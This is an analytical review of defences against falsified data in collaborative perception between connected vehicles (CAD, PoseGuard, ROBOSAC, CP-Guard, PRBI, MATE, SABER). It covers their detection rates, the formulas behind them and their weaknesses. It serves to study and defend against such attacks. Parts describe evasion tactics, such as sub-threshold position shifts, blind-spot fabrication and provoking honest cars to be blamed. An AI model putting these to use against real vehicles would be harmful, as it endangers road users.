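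"Attacks flagged" is the share of all attempted attacks in which CAD raised an alert at the target. "All errors flagged" is recall over the whole scene, counting every vehicle that the fused system missed or falsely detected, whether or not an attack caused the error. Many of those errors are vehicles that the detector missed beyond the range of the maps, where CAD has nothing to compare. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is the main reason that recall falls to between 38 and 43 percent in the tests with erased vehicles, even though CAD flagged more than 80 percent of the attacks in those tests.

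The gap was even wider for an older, cruder attack that scatters dozens of false objects across the scene. CAD flagged every attacked frame but found only 34 to 40 percent of the errors, because many of the false objects were too far away.

The 91.5 percent is higher than any figure in the "attacks flagged" column, and Zhang and colleagues do not show how they calculated it. They probably left out failed attacks, since an attack that changes nothing gives CAD nothing to detect. In the four early- and intermediate-fusion settings, the flagged percentages add up to 332.0 and the success percentages to 362.6. If every flagged attack succeeded, the detection rate among successful attacks would be 332.0/362.6, or 91.6 percent. The false-positive rates in these settings average 2.95 percent, which also fits the reported false-positive rate.

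If this reconstruction is right, the headline figure of 91.5 percent is an average of results ranging from about 97 percent for invented vehicles in early fusion to 84 percent for erased vehicles in intermediate fusion. In the appendix to their published code, Zhang and colleagues list the table among the results that others can reproduce. They repeat the 3 percent figure there but not the 91.5 percent.

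The "ego map only" column shows how CAD performs with one car's map, a comparison that is missing for CPAD. Adding the other cars' maps raises recall by 7 to 14 percentage points. For invented vehicles, the ego vehicle's own lidar accounts for most of CAD's success, which is plausible when the target is so close. The other cars' maps help more with erased vehicles, raising recall from 24 to 38 percent in early fusion and from 29 to 43 percent in intermediate fusion.

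Smaller road users cause more false alarms. Recall was 78 percent in tests with invented pedestrians and 38 percent in tests with erased ones, close to the results for vehicles, but the false-positive rate rose to about 14 percent. The paper prints the labels for these two rates in reverse order, though its commentary makes the meaning clear. Because a pedestrian covers so little ground, CAD has to react to small conflicts, and minor map errors can produce conflicts of the same size.

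Timing errors do more harm than position errors. Zhang and colleagues gave each frame a 50 percent chance of arriving 100 milliseconds late and kept the false-positive rate below 5 percent. Correcting for motion raised recall from 35 to 60 percent in the tests with invented vehicles and from 15 to 40 percent in those with erased ones. Position errors of up to 0.2 metres and heading errors of up to 0.2 degrees lowered recall by only about 3 percentage points.

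### Three cars at Mcity

The researchers also recorded three real cars at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The eight recordings last five seconds each and cover four situations: a right turn on green, an unprotected left turn, a right turn at a T-junction, and a car merging from a parking space. Each situation appears once with an invented vehicle and once with an erased one. One car was the target, another sent the false data, and the third did not falsify its data. The researchers added the false data only when they replayed the recordings, so no car used it while driving.

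CAD had a recall of 85.3 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.6 percent. During the right turn, the invented vehicle was in the deceived car's blind spot, but the honest car could see that the ground there was empty and exposed the fake at a distance of 15 metres. In the merging scene, the approaching vehicle was missing from the fused detections, but the deceived car's own lidar had recorded it. CAD used that lidar data to raise an alert 2.1 seconds before the potential collision.

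On average, the alerts came 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 21 metres in that time, so the warning is useful only if the car reacts almost immediately. CAD took 92 milliseconds to process a frame. All three cars carried the same model of lidar, and the trial did not test a fault affecting two of them at once.

### Blind spots and the question of blame

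CAD can detect false data only where at least one honest car can see the affected spot, because otherwise no honest map can contradict C. In the OPV2V scenes, honest maps covered 95.6 percent of the area within 30 metres of the deceived car and 99.9 percent within 10 metres. But those scenes have several connected cars close together, which is still unusual on real roads.

Broadcasting the maps also reveals which areas no other car can see. Keeping the maps private would not fully prevent this, since *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes a way for an attacker to estimate other cars' blind areas from the other data those cars share.

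CAD also depends on the honest cars' maps being correct. If the ground-removal program in both A and B wrongly removes a low trailer as part of the road, both maps show that space as free. If C's data then lead to a correct detection of the trailer, CAD flags that detection as fabricated.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a conflict does not resolve it. A majority vote could identify the likely liar, but it is unreliable unless most of the cars are honest. In the three-car example, A cannot see the spot, so the vote is one against one. If a fourth car sided with C, the majority would blame B.

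Maps can conflict even when no car has lied. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which every car was honest but lidar could detect an object only from some directions. CAD reported a conflict in about half the frames. Some later systems therefore judge a car by its record over time.

### Small shifts in position

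CAD's minimum conflict area creates another weakness, which two of its designers helped to expose. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied false data that slightly shift a real vehicle's apparent position instead of inventing or erasing a vehicle. An invented car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide can conflict with free ground over its full 7.2 square metres. If false data shift a real car of that size half a metre sideways, only a strip of 2 square metres can conflict, which is below the CAD threshold of about 2.7 square metres in the paper's illustration.

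In single simulated frames with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, CAD detected 47 to 73 percent of manipulations, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. For shifts below 0.5 metres, it detected 4.6 percent. On V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles, it detected 21.5 percent, because maps made from real lidar data often disagreed even without manipulation.

Even a half-metre shift in a vehicle's apparent position can matter, because a car predicts where others are going from their recent positions. A few small shifts in the same direction can look like the start of a lane change. The researchers tested this in a simulator where the deceived car reacted to what it perceived. It braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases. In another set of tests, the false data made a stopped vehicle in the car's path appear to be outside it, and the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases.

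Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose PoseGuard, a defence that checks individual objects in three stages. It first selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the ego vehicle's planned route. It then compares the fused detection of each object with the ego vehicle's own detection, and stops checking the object if the two agree. If they disagree, it cuts out the part of each car's feature map around the object and measures how much these pieces differ. It flags the object if the difference exceeds the 95th percentile for clean cases.

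Concentrating on one object preserves the signal from a small shift. Such a shift affects less than 0.3 percent of a feature map's roughly 140,000 positions, so it barely changes a comparison of whole maps.

In simulated scenarios that lasted several frames, with shifts of at most half a metre per frame, PoseGuard detected 58 to 84 percent of the manipulations, while CAD detected 5 to 13 percent. On scenarios from V2X-Real, PoseGuard detected 49 to 53 percent.

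PoseGuard mainly detects unusually strong features, which are a side effect of the manipulation rather than direct evidence that the position is wrong. When the false features had normal strength, it caught only 9 to 15 percent of single-frame cases in simulation, although these attempts also moved the vehicle less reliably. The paper also describes no separate rule for cars that cannot see the object. A blocked view produces different features from a clear one, so PoseGuard might mistake a blocked view for disagreement. The scenario tests provide little evidence about this because they used vehicles within 10 metres of the deceived car, which could usually see them itself.

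## Testing random groups of teammates for agreement

CAD compares patches of ground and PoseGuard compares single objects. A coarser approach accepts or rejects a whole group of cars at once. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as ROBOSAC, short for "robust collaborative sample consensus". The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) still lists it among current defences, along with several methods that build on it.

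ROBOSAC adapts RANSAC, a standard technique for fitting a line or other model to data that contain outliers. RANSAC fits the model to a few randomly chosen points, counts how many of the other points agree with it, and repeats with new points. In ROBOSAC, the random sample is a group of teammates, the other cars that share features with the ego vehicle.

The ego vehicle first runs its detector on its own features alone. It then draws *s* teammates at random, fuses their features with its own and runs the detector again. It pairs the boxes in the two results and measures how well they overlap. If the two results are close enough, the ego vehicle uses the fused one. Otherwise it draws another group. If *N* groups fail, it uses what it detected alone.

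The "consensus" here is an agreement test, not a vote, because the ego vehicle never compares its teammates with one another. The two results are also not independent, since both use the ego vehicle's own features.

### How many groups to try

Let *r* be the share of attackers among the teammates. A randomly chosen teammate is honest with probability 1 − *r*, so a group of *s* contains no attacker with probability (1 − *r*)ˢ. The chance that *N* groups in a row all contain an attacker is [1 − (1 − *r*)ˢ]ᴺ. If *p* is the wanted chance of drawing at least one attacker-free group, this must equal 1 − *p*, which gives

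N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − r)ˢ),

rounded up. For *r* = 0.2, *s* = 3 and *p* = 0.99, a group is free of attackers with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The formula becomes ln(0.01) / ln(0.488) = 6.4, so the car needs at most seven trials.

The same equation gives the largest group a car can use within a fixed number of trials. With five trials and one attacker in every ten teammates, the car can use groups of four and keep the same 99 percent chance of drawing at least one group that is entirely honest.

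A car entering new traffic would not know *r*, so Li and colleagues added a procedure that first treats every teammate as trustworthy, then tries smaller groups when larger ones fail. With five teammates, its average estimate of *r* was within 0.02 of the true value and took about three frames at most. When all five were attackers, establishing that took 77 trials.

### Results at a simulated junction

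Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC on one 100-frame scene from V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, with six cars at a junction. The attackers altered their features to cause as many detection errors as possible. Li and colleagues measured average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and has a maximum of 100. At the 0.5 overlap threshold, a detected box counts as correct if its overlap with the real box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

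| What the ego vehicle used, with *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 3 | AP at 0.5 | Frames with an accepted group |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates including an attacker, no defence | 39.7 | – |
| Its own sensors only | 63.5 | – |
| ROBOSAC, 1 trial | 69.8 | 45% |
| ROBOSAC, 3 trials | 74.8 | 77% |
| ROBOSAC, 5 trials | 76.6 | 96% |
| ROBOSAC, 7 trials | 77.3 | 100% |
| Three honest teammates | 78.0 | – |
| Five honest teammates | 81.3 | – |

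Without a defence, cooperation was much worse than driving alone. Seven trials recovered almost all the benefit of three honest teammates.

For small teams, the formula overestimates the chance of drawing a group without attackers because it treats each member as drawn separately from a large population. With one attacker among five teammates, only four of the ten possible groups of three are free of attackers, so the true probability is 0.4 instead of 0.512. Seven trials then succeed 97 percent of the time. The error is larger with two attackers, when only one of the ten groups is free of attackers. The formula gives 19 trials, which should succeed 86 percent of the time instead of 99. Li and colleagues measured the same 86 percent.

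Time also limits the number of trials. On the researchers' graphics card, detection took 17 milliseconds alone and 27 with teammates, so the solo run plus seven trials takes about 206 milliseconds. V2X-Sim records five frames per second, so this is slightly longer than the 200 milliseconds between frames. At ten frames per second, only three trials would fit. The researchers' method averaged 2.3 trials per frame, well below the limit, and a car that keeps the same teammates can stop testing once it has found a good group.

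ROBOSAC needs no examples of attacks. Li and colleagues compared it with adversarial training, in which engineers train the detector on manipulated data. The trained detector had an average precision of 75.6 against the kind of attack used in training and 43.2 against another kind. ROBOSAC had 77.9 and 74.5 against the same two kinds.

ROBOSAC only works against attacks that have large effects, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They wrote that they knew of no attack subtle enough to pass the test, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* that ROBOSAC flagged only 1.6 to 4.8 percent of cars that falsified a single object.

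### Splitting the team in half

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *CP-Guard*, replaced random draws with repeated halving, so the ego vehicle does not need to know the share of attackers. It splits its teammates into two groups, fuses each with its own features and compares both results with what it detected alone. It accepts everyone in a group that passes and splits a group that fails, continuing until it has isolated the attackers or found enough honest teammates. (The published pseudocode reverses the comparison for single cars, which would admit the attackers, but the text makes the intention clear.)

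With five teammates, the two methods needed these numbers of checks:

| Attackers among five teammates | ROBOSAC, average (maximum) | CP-Guard, average (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.89 (19) | 4.79 (6) |
| 2 | 10.36 (39) | 6.60 (8) |
| 3 | 8.29 (46) | 7.59 (8) |
| 4 | 4.73 (17) | 8.00 (8) |

Halving is more predictable, but checking five teammates one at a time would take exactly five checks. *Malicious Agent Detection for Robust Multi-Agent Collaborative Perception* (2023) describes a method that checks teammates individually, comparing each one's detections and features with the ego vehicle's. Halving saves effort only when the team is large and attackers are few. Finding one attacker among 100 cars takes at most 14 checks, because each of the seven rounds of splitting requires two.

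Hu and colleagues tested CP-Guard on a different task, in which the software labels each patch of an overhead map as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. The ego vehicle scored 37.1 alone and 40.5 with honest teammates. Under attack, it scored between 14.3 and 29.8 without a defence and between 38.0 and 39.3 with CP-Guard. For pedestrians, however, the defended system scored 20.5 to 20.8, slightly below the 21.2 the ego vehicle scored alone.

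*CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to object detection and made the threshold adjust automatically. The software keeps recent agreement scores from the groups it accepted and those it rejected, and sets the threshold between the two sets. Because the test's own decisions determine which set a score goes into, a wrongly accepted group also affects later thresholds.

On V2X-Sim, CP-uniGuard had an AP of 80.4 and 80.2 against two kinds of attack, compared with ROBOSAC's 77.9 and 74.5. The comparison is uneven because the ROBOSAC figures are identical to those Li and colleagues published in 2023, when they let attackers alter features by up to five times as much and limited the ego vehicle to three of its four honest teammates. On DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded on real roads, CP-uniGuard reached 58.3 and ROBOSAC 42.2. The AP was 36.6 without a defence and 59.4 without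 an attack. The CP-uniGuard paper gives no DAIR-V2X figure for the ego vehicle alone, so it is unclear how much of the 58.3 is due to cooperation.

Errors also accumulate over repeated tests. A clean group fails with probability α, and a group containing an attacker passes with probability β. For *m* attackers among *n* cars, Hu and colleagues bound the chance of misclassifying a car by (α + β) × *m* × log₂ *n*, with the logarithm rounded up. They state that with α + β below 0.01, this chance stays below about 2 percent even for ten attackers among 100 cars. Their formula gives an upper limit of 0.01 × 10 × 7, or 70 percent. The real error rate may be much lower, but the formula does not support the 2 percent figure.

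### Using the previous frame as the reference

All the methods so far compare teammates with the ego vehicle. If something blocks the ego vehicle's sensors, these methods may reject honest teammates for detecting what it missed, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could also interfere with the ego vehicle's lidar from outside.

In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) present PRBI (pseudo-random Bayesian inference), which compares each new set of detections with the last accepted result. It measures similarity as the number of matched objects divided by the number of distinct objects across the two sets. From one frame to the next, the similarity was around 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 during one. PRBI flags a possible attack when the similarity falls below 0.35.

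It then divides all the cars, including the ego vehicle, into two groups, fuses the features within each group and compares both results with the reference. Each car receives its group's result, a pass or a fail. If the groups were random, the probability that a group contained none of *k* attackers would be about 2⁻ᵏ, so the share of passes can be used to estimate the number of attackers. For example, if a quarter of the results are passes, the estimate is two attackers.

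After the first split, PRBI puts the cars with the worst records into one group, sized to match its estimate of the number of attackers, and the rest into the other. If the estimate is too low, each group still contains at least one attacker, so both fail and PRBI raises the estimate. If the estimate is high enough and the ranking is correct, the group with the better records passes and PRBI lowers the estimate. PRBI stops when the estimate is stable and matches the number of cars that have never passed.

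On V2X-Sim with five cars, PRBI averaged 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 6.7 for halving and 7.1 for ROBOSAC. PRBI needed fewer checks partly because it reuses results from earlier frames, while the other two methods start again each frame. PRBI identified every attacker. It wrongly flagged an honest car as an attacker in 6 percent of runs when two of the five cars were attackers, and in no runs with other proportions of attackers under the same settings.

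In tests with one common fusion network, two attackers reduced average precision from 80.7 to between 10.7 and 17.0 without a defense, and to between 68.8 and 71.9 with PRBI. A single car working alone scored 56.4. According to the paper's results section, PRBI recovers between 79.4 and 86.9 percent of the precision lost to an attack. The abstract incorrectly gives these figures as percentages of the precision before the attack.

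PRBI takes much longer with larger groups. It needed two to four frames with five cars, about 100 with 15 and up to 500 with 20. At five frames per second, 500 frames take 100 seconds, and many of the cars would have driven out of range by then.

The method assumes that the first frame is entirely correct, although Yu and colleagues call it "assumption-free". An error in that frame becomes part of the reference for the next. Because the reference is updated with every frame, the method may also miss gradual changes, such as the repeated half-metre shifts that PoseGuard is designed to detect. Li and colleagues had already tried using the previous frame as a reference for ROBOSAC, which raised the speed from 14.2 to 19.2 frames per second but lowered AP from 77.5 to 75.8 and the success rate from 98 to 85 percent.

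Another method, by Liu and colleagues, checks each car against the other teammates. As with CAD, a dispute can remain unresolved if only one honest car can see the object.

### Useful teammates can look like attackers

Every object that only a teammate can detect makes the fused result differ from the ego vehicle's own detections. Suppose the ego vehicle is stuck behind a van and detects four objects, while an honest teammate with a clear view detects the same four and eight more. If the ego vehicle uses PRBI's similarity measure, but with its own detections as the reference, the honest teammate scores 4/12, or 0.33, and fails a threshold of 0.35. A dishonest teammate that reports the same four objects and one nonexistent pedestrian scores 4/5, or 0.80, and passes.

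Raising CP-Guard's threshold helps keep attackers out but can also exclude honest teammates. Hu and colleagues got a map score of 39.3 at the best setting. When they set the threshold too low, CP-Guard let the attacker in and the score fell to 26.0. At the strictest setting, the ego vehicle began to reject honest teammates and the score dropped to 37.5, close to the 37.1 it scored alone.

CP-uniGuard's object-detection score reduces this problem by ignoring objects that appear only in the fused result. It pairs each box the ego vehicle detected on its own with a box in the fused result, and lowers the score if the paired box is missing, displaced or less certain. An honest teammate can therefore reveal the woman behind the van without penalty, but a dishonest one can just as easily invent a pedestrian there. Hu and colleagues concede that attackers who coordinate false objects in the ego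 vehicle's blind spot may evade their checks.

CAD at least separates these cases from ordinary disagreement by marking as unknown any space that the ego vehicle cannot see. ROBOSAC, CP-uniGuard and PRBI compare lists of boxes without recording which areas were visible, so they treat a new object in hidden space the same as one on a clear road.

Using the previous fused frame, as PRBI does, helps with objects that teammates have already revealed, but a single false or missing object still has little effect on the score. Yu and colleagues argue in the supplement to *All Vehicles Can Lie* that if false data leave the similarity high, they have not significantly affected perception and so do no irreversible harm. But if one of twelve objects disappears, the similarity is still 11/12, or 0.92, even when the missing object is a pedestrian in the car's path.

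### The assumption inside (1 − r)ˢ

The derivation of *N* counts a draw as successful if the group contains no attacker, represented by the term (1 − *r*)ˢ. It uses this as a proxy for what matters to the driver, whether the fused result is correct. But 1 − *r* includes teammates that honestly fail to detect the pedestrian as well as those that detect her.

The substitution does little harm if honest cars make different mistakes, because others in the group can detect what one car misses. It fails if the ego vehicle and its teammates run the same detector and miss the same objects. Suppose that in a fraction *c* of frames, a shared fault makes every car miss the pedestrian. Neither the ego vehicle's own result nor the fused result includes her, so the first group passes.

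Even if every attacker-free group detects her in all other frames, the chance of a correct result is only (1 − *c*) × *p*. With *c* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.99, that is 0.94. Doubling the trials from 7 to 14 raises *p* above 0.9999, but the chance of a correct result stays just under 0.95.

Redefining *r* as the share of cars that are wrong for any reason would not fix the formula. With the exponent *s*, the formula multiplies the individual teammates' chances, which assumes that their errors are independent. With the exponent *N*, it assumes that each new group has a separate chance of success. When a fault affects every car, drawing again gives another group with the same fault. The ego vehicle would not draw again anyway, because the test would already have passed.

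This failure could occur in all the experiments, because ROBOSAC and its successors ran the same network on every car. None of the papers measures how often all the cars missed the same object. Using the previous frame as the reference does not solve the problem, because a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame may well miss her again a fifth of a second later, and the two results would then agree.

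## Keeping a trust score for each car

ROBOSAC and CP-Guard judge each car afresh in every frame, so they treat a car that sent false data a second ago the same as one that has been accurate for an hour. A trust score keeps a record of each car's past accuracy. It is a number between 0 and 1 that rises when other evidence confirms the car's reports and falls when it contradicts them.

### Turning counts into a score

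The usual formula comes from e-commerce. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed rating traders by counting the good and bad feedback about them.

For a car, let *r* be the number of confirmed reports and *s* the number of contradicted ones. The car's true reliability *p*, the chance that its next report is correct, is unknown. Bayesian statistics describes such a quantity with a probability distribution and updates the distribution after every observation. If all values of *p* are equally likely at first, the updated density is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. This is a Beta distribution with parameters α = r + 1 and β = s + 1, and its mean is the trust score:

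T = α / (α + β) = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A new car starts at 0.5. After seven confirmed reports and one contradicted one, its score is 8/10, or 0.8. A car with 79 confirmed and 19 contradicted reports also scores 0.8, but its distribution is narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.12. A system that keeps the whole distribution can therefore treat the car with only eight reports more cautiously.

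A long good record can also protect a participant that turns dishonest. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up through honest sales and praise for each other. Under the formula above, a car with 1,000 confirmed reports could send about 1,000 false ones before its score fell to 0.5.

Jøsang and Ismail address this by multiplying both counts by a factor below 1 before adding each new report, so that older feedback counts for less. With a factor of 0.9, the two counts can never total more than 10, and the same car's score drops below 0.5 after seven false reports.

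Forgetting does not help against the sellers who praised each other. The formula adds up feedback from different sources. Jøsang and Ismail say these sources must be independent, meaning that the same feedback must not count twice. With cars, two separate reports can contain the same mistake, and the formula then counts them as two confirmations.

### Scoring cars and objects together

No sensor measures a car's trustworthiness directly, so other evidence has to confirm or contradict the car's reports. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, address this by scoring the reported objects as well as the cars. MATE, the multi-agent trust estimator, runs on a central computer that receives each participant's position, its list of tracked objects and an estimate of the area it can see. The computer merges the lists and keeps a Beta distribution for each participant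 and object. Unlike ROBOSAC, MATE does not assume that the ego vehicle is reliable.

Suppose a car has a score of 0.8 and an object has a score of 0.9. If the car reports the object, MATE adds 0.8 to the object's α. If the car should be able to see the object but does not report it, MATE adds 0.8 to the object's β. The object's score also affects the car's. Reporting the object adds about 0.9 to the car's α and 0.1 to its β, while omitting it adds about 0.1 to α and 0.9 to β. If the object is outside the car's field of view, neither score changes, so a car behind the van does not lose trust for failing to report the woman.

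MATE also gives contradictions more weight than confirmations, so trust falls faster than it rises. Between observations, it can move each distribution back towards its starting point, which is another form of forgetting. The central computer then gives trusted cars more influence over each object's estimated position. It flags objects with low scores but keeps tracking them, because they still provide evidence about the cars.

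The scores of cars and objects depend on each other, so MATE updates the objects' scores first, using the cars' previous scores, and then updates the cars' scores. Hallyburton and Pajic could not prove that this process always settles, but it consistently did in their experiments.

Suppose four cars, each with a score of 0.8, can all see the same spot. One reports a vehicle there and the other three do not. In each frame, the reported vehicle's α grows by 0.8 and its β by 2.4, so its score moves towards 0.8/3.2, or 0.25. The car that reported the vehicle loses trust and the other three gain trust. This is the right outcome if the vehicle is invented. But if the vehicle is real and the other three run a detector that misses it, the calculation is the same, and the only correct car loses trust.

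Hallyburton and Pajic assume that participants with separate sensors make uncorrelated errors when they observe the same scene. But in their tests, the ground vehicles all used one set of detector weights and the raised roadside sensors all used another, so participants of the same type could share blind spots. They also treat the scores as independent to keep the calculation manageable, and acknowledge that one wrongly distrusted object could make a reliable car look unreliable.

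Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at simulated junctions with four participants, using an error measure that combines position errors with missing and extra objects. When one participant invented stationary objects, MATE removed 94 percent of the added error. When two of the four invented moving objects, it removed 76 percent on average and gave both participants low trust scores. The invented objects moved at random, and Hallyburton and Pajic warn that several participants reporting the same false object would be harder to identify. In a third test, one participant left two real objects out of its reports. The merged picture hardly changed, because others could see the objects, but the participant's trust score still fell.

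They also report that MATE detects compromised participants with "near 90% accuracy". Accuracy here measures how close the scores came to the ideal values of 1 for a reliable participant and 0 for a compromised one, not the share of participants that MATE classified correctly. An accuracy of 87 percent means that the scores were 0.13 away from the ideal on average.

### How correct reports hide a false one

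MATE scores objects separately but still combines everything a car reports into one score for the car. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu and colleagues argue that correct reports about unrelated objects can therefore hide a persistent false one, a problem they call evidence dilution.

Suppose a car reports 19 real objects correctly in every frame, along with one nonexistent pedestrian. The simple counting formula gives these scores:

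| Frames observed | One score for the car | Separate score for the false pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The car's score settles near 0.95 no matter how long the others watch it, while a separate score for its reports about the pedestrian falls below 0.1 within ten frames. With *m* correct reports for each false one, the car's score approaches m/(m + 1), so the same false report lowers the score less on a busier street, where the car makes more correct reports. *TruPercept* (2019), an earlier trust score, showed a similar effect in a simulation. A car's score fell from 0.81 to 0.15 when it reported one nonexistent vehicle, and to zero when it reported three.

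Forgetting old reports doesn't solve this, because the recent ones have the same 19-to-1 mixture. Heavier penalties lower the score, but they lower honest cars' scores too. An honest car that makes a different mistake in each frame and is right about the other 19 objects also scores 0.95. If every contradiction counts nine times, both cars drop to 19/28, or 0.68.

Liu and colleagues tested whether heavier penalties helped MATE detect cars that invented a single object. The standard version flagged 11 percent of the dishonest cars and 10 percent of the honest ones. With penalties four times as heavy, it flagged 36 percent of the dishonest cars and 32 percent of the honest ones, which is still little better than choosing cars at random.

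### One score for each car and object

Their alternative, SABER (selective agent–object Bayesian estimation of reliability), keeps MATE's general score for each car. When a car's reports about an object look persistently wrong, SABER adds a separate score for that car's reports about that object.

SABER first has to decide which combinations to examine. When Liu and colleagues ran the detector on individual cars, most of its errors involved objects more than 50 metres away, and most were brief. SABER therefore considers only objects near at least one of the cars and looks for repeated errors. It does this with a cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and that factories use to detect changes in quality.

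Suppose an honest car fails to report a visible object in 5 percent of frames, and SABER is set to detect a car that does so in 50 percent. Each omission adds ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.30, to a running total. Each correct report subtracts 0.64, because ln(0.5/0.95) = −0.64. The total never goes below zero.

Four correct reports are enough to remove a single omission from the total. Three omissions in a row bring the total to 6.91. The sequence omission, omission, report, omission gives 2.30, 4.61, 3.96 and 6.27, so one correct report does not cancel the earlier omissions. If the threshold were 6, both sequences would trigger a closer examination. On average, the total rises only if the car omits the object in more than about 22 percent of frames. SABER estimates the normal error rate from clean recordings and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those recordings exceed it. A second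 running total works the same way for objects that a car reports without support from the other cars.

Crossing the threshold does not prove that the car is dishonest. SABER next estimates whether the object exists, using only the other cars' reports. In the example with four cars, the invented vehicle reached a score of 0.25 instead of zero because the car that invented it also vouched for it. Without that car's reports, the vehicle's α would stop growing and its score would approach zero. SABER also removes the accused car's influence on the other cars' trust scores, which determine how much their evidence counts. (Self-support is a general problem for reputation systems, and *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes a similar score that web entities cannot refresh themselves.)

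Let *q* be the resulting score for the object. A car's consistency is *q* if it reports the object and 1 − *q* if it omits it. The weight of this evidence is proportional to |2*q* − 1|. When the other cars are nearly certain that an object exists, with *q* = 0.95, omitting it counts heavily against a car. When *q* is 0.5, the report or omission has no weight, because the other cars have provided no useful evidence either way.

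The separate score starts at the car's general trust score, so a car with a good record starts well above 0.5. To stop this from delaying detection, SABER multiplies the new evidence and adds recent contradictions that it recorded while the running total was still below the threshold.

Finally, the lowest separate score caps the car's trust. If a car has a general score of 0.95 and a score of 0.08 for one object, its trust is 0.08. Correct reports about the other 19 objects can't raise it. SABER lifts the cap if the car's reports about the disputed object agree with the other cars' evidence for long enough.

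Liu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time to measure how much each contributes. With the threshold unchanged, allowing the accused car to support its own claims cut detection from 90 to 6 percent for hidden objects and from 100 percent to zero for invented ones. Replacing the separate scores with one combined score cut detection less, to 69 percent for hidden objects and 75 percent for invented ones. Some of these losses occur because each change also shifts the scores relative to the threshold. Even when the researchers adjusted the threshold to detect at least 90 percent of dishonest cars, each reduced version flagged more honest cars than the full system did.

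### SABER against the earlier methods

The main comparison used 688 cases from OPV2V with three to five cars, one of which sent false data. Each case had ten clean frames followed by ten with false data. Liu and colleagues compared SABER with MATE and, for intermediate fusion, with ROBOSAC and LUCIA, a method that reduces a car's influence when its features differ from those of the others. These are the results when the dishonest car hid or invented one object:

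| Fusion and false data | Method | Dishonest cars flagged | Honest cars flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, hidden | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% | 0.94 |
| | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% | 0.98 |
| Late, invented | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% | 0.53 |
| | SABER | 100.0% | 5.6% | 0.96 |
| Intermediate, hidden | ROBOSAC | 3.9% | 3.5% | – |
| | LUCIA | 30.0% | 27.7% | 0.52 |
| | MATE | 94.7% | 26.0% | 0.87 |
| | SABER | 85.9% | 1.3% | 0.96 |
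| Intermediate, invented | ROBOSAC | 1.9% | 1.9% | – |
| | LUCIA | 27.1% | 27.4% | 0.49 |
| | MATE | 34.3% | 20.7% | 0.63 |
| | SABER | 87.6% | 1.4% | 0.97 |

MATE catches slightly more of the cars that hide an object, but it also flags many more honest ones. It is weak at detecting invented objects. A real object already has a record that several cars support, so a car that omits it clearly contradicts that record. An invented object has no such record, and the main evidence for it is the dishonest car's own reports.

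The intermediate-fusion rows use the kind of false data that CAD's designers developed, and results differed for other kinds. LUCIA did best when the false data altered the whole feature map, flagging 91 percent of dishonest cars and 3 percent of honest ones, while SABER flagged 86 percent and 2 percent. Against a weaker method of altering features, SABER flagged only 49 percent of the cars that tried to hide an object and 56 percent of those that tried to invent one. There was less to detect because many of those attempts did not change what the car appeared to report.

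The perfect score for invented objects in late fusion depends on how long the false object is present. When it was present for ten frames, or about one second, SABER flagged every car that reported one. It flagged 27 percent of those cars after seven frames and 1 percent after five. The AUC after five frames was still 0.95, so a different threshold would have caught more, but the researchers kept the threshold fixed. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about seven metres in five frames, which may be far enough for a false pedestrian to cause hard braking.

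When dishonest cars are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can flag many more honest cars than dishonest ones. Before the false data began, SABER flagged between 0.6 and 1.5 percent of cars in late fusion, and MATE flagged 22 to 23 percent. If one car in a thousand were dishonest and these rates applied to the rest, SABER would flag between 6 and 15 honest cars for every dishonest one, and MATE would flag more than 200.

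The test cases also favour SABER because at least two honest cars could see the location of every invented object. With only one honest witness, a dispute can remain unresolved, as it can with CAD. Liu and colleagues excluded cars that hide an object by falsely declaring it out of view, and they did not test several dishonest cars working together.

SABER would miss a shared fault for the same reason MATE does. If most of the other cars fail to detect the pedestrian, *q* falls towards zero and SABER treats the correct report as the false one. Removing the accused car's evidence makes this worse, because that car is the only one that has detected her. The cap then reduces the accused car's influence on every other object too.

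### When an honest car gets the blame

A trust score treats a car that repeatedly disagrees with the others as unreliable. But two honest cars can perceive the same object differently because they see it from different sides. A field-of-view estimate can show that a car had a clear line of sight to an object, but not that its detector could recognise the object from that angle.

In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu and colleagues showed that an outsider can provoke such disagreements without sending any false messages, which leads the defence to blame an honest car. This happened in at most 87.76 percent of scenarios, when MATE was used with one particular detector on OPV2V. With an ordinary vehicle in the scene, MATE distrusted the same car in 12.93 percent of scenarios.

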